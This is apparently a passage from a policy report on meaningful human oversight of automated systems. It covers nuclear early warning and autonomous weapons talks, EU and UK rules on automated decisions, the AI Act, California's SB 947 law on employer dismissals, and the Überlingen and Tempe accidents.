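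The word "informing" probably extends these promises to early warning, because a president would decide based on a report that missiles were coming. It is unclear how much of the early warning process they cover. Using software to sort satellite data before any officer sees it might not count as a critical action. An officer who simply passes on the software's conclusion might also count as the human in the loop.

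China's commitment is narrower. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't mention early warning. Software could detect an apparent attack, classify it as real and alert a president that he had six minutes left, and both countries would have kept this commitment as long as he made the decision himself. In the Cold War false alarms, protection came mostly from the people who evaluated the warnings, such as Petrov.

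None of these statements is a treaty or provides for inspections, and Russia is not a party to any of them. A new US administration can also replace its predecessor's posture review. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should help commanders make nuclear decisions faster and better but must never make those decisions for them. A president could still depend entirely on software for his information about an attack. He might then have formal authority over the decision but not real authority, like a bank employee who relies on a fraud score.

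### The UN talks in 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules at the 2021 review conference. At the time, 40 countries were calling for new law, including China, which wanted to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development.

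On 5 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text that could be the basis for an international instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said the text reaffirmed the need for meaningful human control.

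She also complained that governments had diluted it in the final hours. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment. Russia, the United States and others secured changes that removed references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four cover much of what Roff and Moyes had asked for in 2016. Without them, the text still calls for human control but gives less detail about what a person would need to exercise it. The experts also cut references to design and development, and limited the text to the law of armed conflict instead of all international law.

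The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate".

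The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. They will recommend its legal form in 2028, so it is not yet clear whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome, Anews reported, and urged governments to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had backed at the UN General Assembly in October.

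### A treaty or the existing law?

Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and it requires attackers to take feasible precautions. These rules apply to every weapon, whether or not a person pulls the trigger. The US and Russian governments prefer to apply them through national guidelines. The US has also argued, including in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, that autonomous functions can reduce civilian deaths by making weapons more accurate, and that a badly drawn ban would lose this benefit. A treaty would also be difficult to verify, because a software update could turn a weapon that waits for human approval into one that fires without it.

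Supporters of a treaty reply that the general rules don't specify how much human control is enough. The people who wrote those rules could assume that a person would judge whether an attack was proportionate, so they had little reason to address the question. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a prohibition could stop a government from buying a weapon, whereas much of the existing law concerns what an attacker knew and did at the time of an attack. The duty to review new weapons does apply earlier, but each state conducts its own reviews and seldom publishes them.

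In a speech published as *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the head of the ICRC warned that the chance to regulate these weapons before they are widely used was "rapidly shrinking." Shortly before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations said armies were reportedly already testing and deploying them. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get hold of them.

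Countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and five of Russia's neighbours have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear invasion. A treaty without the main military powers might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the countries with the most money to develop them.

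The argument that existing law is enough is strongest on the question of which attacks are lawful, since a new treaty would mostly repeat the existing rules. It is weaker on human control, because governments that rely on the same law disagree about what it requires. Neither relying on existing law nor adopting a treaty would do much about target-nomination software, unless the treaty covered more than weapons that fire by themselves.

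### Control before the weapon is switched on

Article 36's original demand and the commander's button are both based on the idea that a person should be able to stop an attack at the last moment. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that the last moment is the least reliable point for human control. He gives the example of a report that links a white van to a threat. A soldier who then sees a white van has to judge from its movements, the time and the surroundings whether it carries explosives or shopping.

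Santoro argues that designers can build these clues into a program if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Any rule for attacking vans must balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and he thinks political and military leaders should make that choice in advance instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unexpected pattern of attacks, but they wouldn't second-guess each target.

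This fits the experimental results on rushed reviewers. If a program classifies 95 out of 100 vans correctly and a tired operator classifies 80 correctly from the same images, she makes the results worse when she replaces its answers with her own. If she always accepts its answers, her veto has no effect.

The obvious objection is that designers can't foresee every situation. Santoro replies that a situation too unusual for a program trained on a lot of data will probably be too unusual for a frightened human too. But a person who doesn't understand what she is seeing can hold fire, call for another look or ask a colleague who knows the village instead of guessing. A program can do this too, but only if its designers have specified when, and it may assign high confidence to its reading of a scene unlike any in its training data. Its mistakes also repeat. A soldier who misreads a local wedding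 custom may attack one convoy, while a program that makes the same error could attack every such convoy until somebody notices.

Santoro limits his claim to operators who have "no more information than the system itself possesses." That leaves out many important cases, such as when an operator hears on the radio that the van is taking a patient to hospital. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and a general rule set months earlier can't reveal this on its own. At Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. They stopped too late to save most of those who died, but without that veto the attack might have killed more people.

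Control at the design stage also depends on designers exercising it. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, which is the job Santoro wants to give operators. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small. Still, the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts as of February.

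Governments and suppliers may also disagree about who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans, while the defense secretary insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The company sued after the government moved to exclude it (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) warns that a supplier allowed to set such limits could change or withdraw a model and so alter what an army can do. But a supplier's refusal can be one of the few outside checks on a military that writes its own rules.

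Wei and Shu propose, but haven't tested, a design that combines early and late control. The software could only give advice, which people could reject without disrupting the rest of the work. They could also see which data and model version had produced it. Doubtful or especially serious cases would go automatically to a more senior reviewer. This would spare commanders from studying every target in equal depth, but somebody has to decide in advance what makes a case doubtful. A school that an old database lists as a barracks might look like a routine target and never reach the senior reviewer.

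## When does civil law treat the human as the decision-maker?

An army seldom has to show a court that an officer's approval of a target was meaningful, but a bank that refuses a loan or an employer that dismisses a worker may have to show that a person really took part in the decision. In Europe, this question comes up mainly under data protection law, which gives people extra rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. The EU's AI Act and a new employment law in California address it differently.

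### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the result.

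The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. A bank could have an employee click "refuse" on every application with a low score and then claim that a human made the decision. It could also buy the score from another company, which could say that it only supplied information.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to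 the EU's highest court.

That court, the CJEU, gave its answer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It reasoned as follows.

1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and its preamble uses the word broadly. It can cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Software alone produced the score, which nobody disputed.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. A score with that effect significantly affects the person.
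4. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its method to OQ, because it hadn't decided anything. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ would be left without the explanation she had a right to.

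SCHUFA was the evaluator here, and the bank authorised and carried out the refusal. Although the bank had the formal right to decide, SCHUFA had much of the real authority. The judgment imposes legal duties on the evaluator as well. Its logic extends to firms that score tenants for landlords or rank job applicants for employers, which can't avoid Article 22 merely because the landlord or employer formally makes the decision.

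The CJEU held that credit scoring of this kind is allowed only under one of the exceptions. Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that the court returned the case to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts that it does, because the German statute regulates how a score is used but not how it is produced.

The CJEU also did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal scholars, points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. Suppose one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, while another checks their payslips and lends to 300 of every 1,000. The agency calculates the score the same way for both banks, but it may be making a legal decision only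 about the first bank's applicants. Its duties would then depend on how each bank uses the score, which it may not be able to see.

In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, the same court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

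Breaking these rules can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with a fine of €825 million for Uber.

### What counts as a real reviewer

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK rules from a technology body for London's councils, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Human involvement before a decision may take it outside the rules on automated decisions, while review after a complaint is one of the safeguards those rules require. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much a person was involved before the decision, since they owe the applicant fewer duties if they can show that the involvement was genuine.

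The EDPS, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, set out in 2025 what a reviewer needs. Its paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, but a regulator could use it as a checklist. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: a means of overriding the system, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to use that power, and intentions that fit the job. It adds that employers should provide enough time and training, and that some tasks require expertise in the subject.

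Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and the group determined how much help each person received. Advisers could change the result, but this was difficult in practice because they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

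From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review. More training in how the software worked would have done little to change this.

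Where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the system is making the decisions and design oversight accordingly. This presumption is stricter than checking whether a person signed the decision.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics. A bank employee who looks at a credit score and little else would probably not count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The new test took effect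 on 5 February 2026.

The Act loosened the rules at the same time. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. While Parliament was considering the bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them when no sensitive data is involved. People can still ask for a human to intervene after an automated system turns them down, but they have to know that they can and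 find time to do it.

In March 2026 the ICO, the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises it in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. The reviewer must consider the case before the decision affects the person, be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. She must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some decisions unchecked. By this standard, the Cigna doctors who rejected claims in bulk would not have been meaningfully involved, though British law didn't apply to them.

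Many employers may be failing this test without knowing it. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO looked at recruitment software and found that many employers described it as a support for human decisions, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. If so, these employers owed applicants safeguards they may not have been providing.

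The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, the ICO still listed it as forthcoming. A statutory code that courts must take into account will follow, but Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says it is not expected to take effect until 2027.

The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services than for companies, which have to show that someone was meaningfully involved. An intelligence service's decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A human on the loop, such as an officer who could have stepped in but never looked, would therefore take the decision outside the rule.

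### The AI Act: who builds and who staffs

Data protection law is concerned with what happened in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act applies earlier, starting with how a company designs a "high-risk" system. This category includes software for hiring and credit scoring, but not software that detects financial fraud, such as a program that flags suspicious payments. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

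Article 14, in the current text from the European Commission, is mostly about the provider. The first paragraph requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The third requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take.

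The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

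Suppose a supplier sells software that ranks job applicants. It explains what the scores mean, documents the known errors and includes a button for changing a ranking. An employer buys the software, then tells one recruiter to get through 400 applications an hour and justify every change to her manager. The supplier may have met its obligations under Article 14 while the employer has failed to meet its own under Article 26(2). Article 26(2) doesn't mention time, but nine seconds per applicant is hard to describe as the support it requires.

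Laws rarely name a psychological effect, but this one names automation bias. It only requires that people be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency, and Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness alone is not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They also note that the awareness rule is aimed at providers, although some causes of the bias lie in the deployer's workplace. A regulator could still require more than awareness by relying on the word "effectively" in the first paragraph.

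These duties don't apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

### How an inspector could test oversight

An inspector could begin with the instructions, the training records, the override button and the reviewer's job description. These would show that someone could have overseen the decisions, but not whether anyone did.

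The rate at which reviewers agree with the machine is easy to calculate from existing records, but it doesn't show how well they review. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, in which officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. Whether that suggests blind acceptance depends on how accurate the system is. If a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 950 times. A reviewer who reverses 50 cases at random will also agree with it 950 times, but will spoil about 47 correct results.

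An inspector could tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors, a method that can also show how independent two checkers are. If the inspector planted 100 wrong recommendations, the perfect reviewer would reject all of them and the random one would reject about five. Airport security already does something similar by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images and telling the screener at once whether she caught them. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, and the test must not cause anyone to be refused a loan.

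The inspector would also need a pass mark, such as rejecting 60 of the 100, but the Act doesn't set one. The right mark probably differs between a system that sorts job applications and one that reads scans. The EDPS has called for standard measures of how well oversight works. Until they exist, companies can most easily prove compliance with paperwork.

### A dismissal in California

California's law covers a narrower subject and gives the reviewer a more definite task. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), but signed its successor on 30 September 2026. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) called it the first such law in the United States. The law applies from 1 July 2027, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

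Suppose warehouse software scores workers using data from their hand scanners, and it recommends dismissing one worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes a shift.

1. The employer may not dismiss her by relying solely on the software.
2. If it relies on the software "primarily", it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the score or other relevant information, such as her manager's evaluations, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses.
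3. If the reviewer can't corroborate the score, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
4. If the dismissal goes ahead, the employer must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. She can then ask for a description of her own data.

The third step gives the reviewer real power, because the employer can't use the score if her check fails. The weakness is in the second step. If the scanner was broken, its log will still show 40 idle minutes, and the score will match it. Comparing the two isn't an independent check, since both come from the same faulty scanner. A short conversation with the worker's supervisor might reveal the problem, but the law lets the reviewer choose either method. It also sets no requirements for her training or the time she gets.

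Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the law doesn't define. An employer might say that the score was one factor among several, and would then owe neither corroboration nor notice. The legislature partly anticipated this argument. Once somebody shows in legal proceedings that the employer used such software for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

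The worker can't bring that case herself under this law. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause letting workers sue, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A company that unlawfully dismissed 200 people, with one violation each, would owe $100,000 in civil penalties, although a court could also award punitive damages. A worker who never receives the notice may not realise that software was involved in her dismissal.

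| Rule | When it applies | What it asks of the human | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | To intervene if the person asks | How strongly a lender must draw on a score |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | No human is meaningfully involved in a significant decision | To intervene if the person asks | What "meaningful" means, until guidance or regulations settle it |
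| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | A company uses a high-risk system | To understand, monitor and, if necessary, override it | How well she has to do this |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | To corroborate the result | What "primarily" means, and whether the check must be independent |

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because officials can say a human checks it, and helps agencies and their suppliers avoid blame.

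Britain's school exams in 2020 illustrate his concern. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Disadvantaged students suffered most, a pattern that someone reviewing a single student's grade would have had little chance of noticing. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

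The experiments on automation bias only partly support Green's premise, because skilled people do catch some of a machine's mistakes. A person denied a benefit may also need to tell someone about a circumstance that the software has no field for. Abolishing human review because it often works badly would also take away her chance to do so.

Green's proposal avoids much of this objection because he doesn't want to abolish review. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The EDPS also supports institutional review before deployment, in addition to oversight during use. Reviewers could have asked Ofqual which schools would lose most, but they couldn't have anticipated every student's circumstances. A review board can also approve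 plans without scrutiny, as easily as a clerk can approve decisions. Green's proposal concerns governments, so a private lender would need a different body to approve its plans.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, worries that the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Accident investigators also criticised Uber for not ensuring that its drivers stayed attentive, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

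The driver wasn't doing her job, and a rule that excused everyone in her position would remove one reason to pay attention. But Uber was also at fault, because it put one person in a monotonous job that people are known to do badly. In civil cases the employer usually pays for an employee's negligence at work, though the employee can still lose her job and reputation or face criminal charges.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, object that lawmakers often add a human without saying what the human is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they list several possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. These roles call for different people and working conditions. If a council's software refuses someone housing benefit, a reviewer meant to catch errors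 needs the income records and the ability to redo the calculation. A reviewer meant to give the applicant a fair hearing needs time to listen, and her skill at arithmetic matters less. A clerk with five minutes and no instructions will probably neither catch errors nor give the applicant a fair hearing.

The best defence of vague wording such as "human intervention" is that a general law can't easily choose one role for the human that suits every hospital, bank and employer. Regulators can fill in the details sector by sector. A legislature can be more specific when it regulates a single kind of decision, as California did, although the word "corroborate" still leaves the employer a lot of discretion.

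### Who answers for a vendor's mistake?

Suppose a credit agency confuses an applicant with someone of the same name and gives her a low score. A bank employee sees the score, cannot check it, and refuses the loan.

The employee is the least likely of the three to be liable. The GDPR places duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the bank, and the employee acts on its behalf. Buying the score from an agency doesn't excuse the bank. In Britain, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) addresses organisations that use outside vendors' tools as well as those that build their own. The AI Act will separately require the bank to staff its oversight properly. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the agency also has duties of its own if the bank draws strongly on its score.

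It is less clear who would have to compensate her. The GDPR lets people claim for damage caused by a breach of its rules. If two companies are involved in the same processing and both are responsible for the damage, she can claim the full amount from either. But a court might treat the agency's scoring and the bank's lending as separate processing, and she would then have to show what each did wrong. The AI Act provides for fines but gives her no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier but abandoned it in 2025.

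A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused the harm. This could help a patient whose cancer was missed by faulty software. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it won't help the loan applicant.

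American courts are still working out when a vendor is liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that hiring software had discriminated against him, and sued Workday, which made the software, instead of the employers that had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the hiring to its software. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

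Software that acts by itself makes it harder to identify the responsible person, because there may be no employee at the end of the process. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks without approval at each step. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO said an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance, and suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. An injured person would then at least have a name to start with. But if the owner has forty agents and no time to check what they do, registration could put a new person in the moral crumple zone.

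## When should perceiving and acting be separated, and when joined?

An organisation can make someone responsible for each machine and still give that person too little time to judge, or a job so dull that she stops watching. A flight crew over southern Germany in 2002 had about 35 seconds to choose between two contradictory orders, and the accident that followed is an argument for joining perception to action. The 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, is mostly an argument for separating them, because one person had to watch the road, judge the danger and brake for a car that usually drove without her help.

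### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near the town of Überlingen. Each had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and calculates when each will be closest. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger remains, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so the aircraft move apart.

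The German accident investigator reconstructed what happened in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe. He tries to phone Zurich, which is controlling both aircraft, but can't get through |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
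| 35 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot questioned the descent again, but he had no official function on that flight and nobody pursued his doubt. The controller also told the crew the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from the left.

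The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed the same source of orders, whether the controller or TCAS. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

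The crews had no consistent rule for conflicts between air traffic control and TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority, while international training guidance from 1997 told pilots to follow TCAS.

### Why the cockpit warning now comes first

Under the current rule, reproduced in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart, and resumes that responsibility only after acknowledging that the crew has returned, or is returning,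 to its cleared route.

TCAS therefore perceives and evaluates, while the pilot acts and has only a narrow right to refuse. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, explained in a letter to governments, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), that a controller may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory. The controller's radar also updates more slowly than TCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Even a pilot who can see another aircraft should follow the advisory, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered it.

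Pilots often don't follow the rule exactly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA) and a pilots' association, describes a study of a year of European radar data in which pilots followed 38 percent of advisories correctly and flew the opposite way in 34 percent. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports that compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but that pilots still weren't following almost a third correctly. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow advisories through the autopilot, which joins perception and action even more closely.

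In the minutes before the advisory, however, a second person might have prevented the emergency. The Zurich controller was working at two screens and handling a delayed Airbus while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and, without his knowledge, his visual conflict alarm. The investigators recommended keeping at least two controllers on active duty at all times. A second controller would have had time to notice the conflict before TCAS reacted, but a second opinion during the last 35 seconds was dangerous.

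### One operator in Tempe

Uber originally put two people in each self-driving test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, after introducing a tablet that made note-taking easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. About five months later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian while its operator was streaming a video on her phone.

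The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When the software recognised the danger, it held back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. By then it could no longer avoid the crash, so it didn't brake hard, although doing so could have made the impact less severe. Uber had also turned off the car's original emergency braking, partly because that system's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

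The operator looked up about one second before impact, whereas an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that ranking these causes this way doesn't fit the board's own account of how people lose vigilance. He notes that the vehicle had completed the test route 72 times, which would make it hard for anyone to keep expecting trouble.

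We can't know whether a second operator would have saved the pedestrian. The original second operator had another task, unlike the dedicated watchers on railway lines, but the NTSB considered that person a second chance to notice a hazard and a reminder to the driver to do her job. A camera also filmed the operators. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings, but in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules this way.

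Uber later restored the second operator and made watching the road part of that person's job. It added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports the lapse to a supervisor. It also restored the car's original emergency braking and stopped suppressing emergency braking in its own system. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 miles an hour to 25.

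Another approach is to keep the driver physically involved. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 people in a driving simulator whose automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one version, the driver and the automation both steered continuously, and in the other, the automation gave way when the driver applied enough force. Drivers felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, and felt less understood by the car when their steering conflicted with its own. The experiment compared how drivers felt, so it doesn't establish which version would prevent more crashes. The participants were mostly young people from one university, and they met a failure in every automated trial, unlike Uber's operator.

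### Four questions for a designer

**How much time is there?** An evaluator can't prevent harm if she finishes after it has happened. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for a person to supervise. Engineers control it by setting strict limits in advance. This works when they understand the machine and its surroundings well, but is less reliable for a system that operates in many changing situations.

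**Can people undo the action?** A bank can lift a hold on a payment, but it may never recover money it has sent to a thief. Reversible actions can go ahead before review, provided that somebody does review them later. Irreversible actions have to wait for review, though the review needn't be immediate. Baum and Laux point out that a manager who checks a day's decisions in one batch can still prevent mistakes if none takes effect before she finishes.

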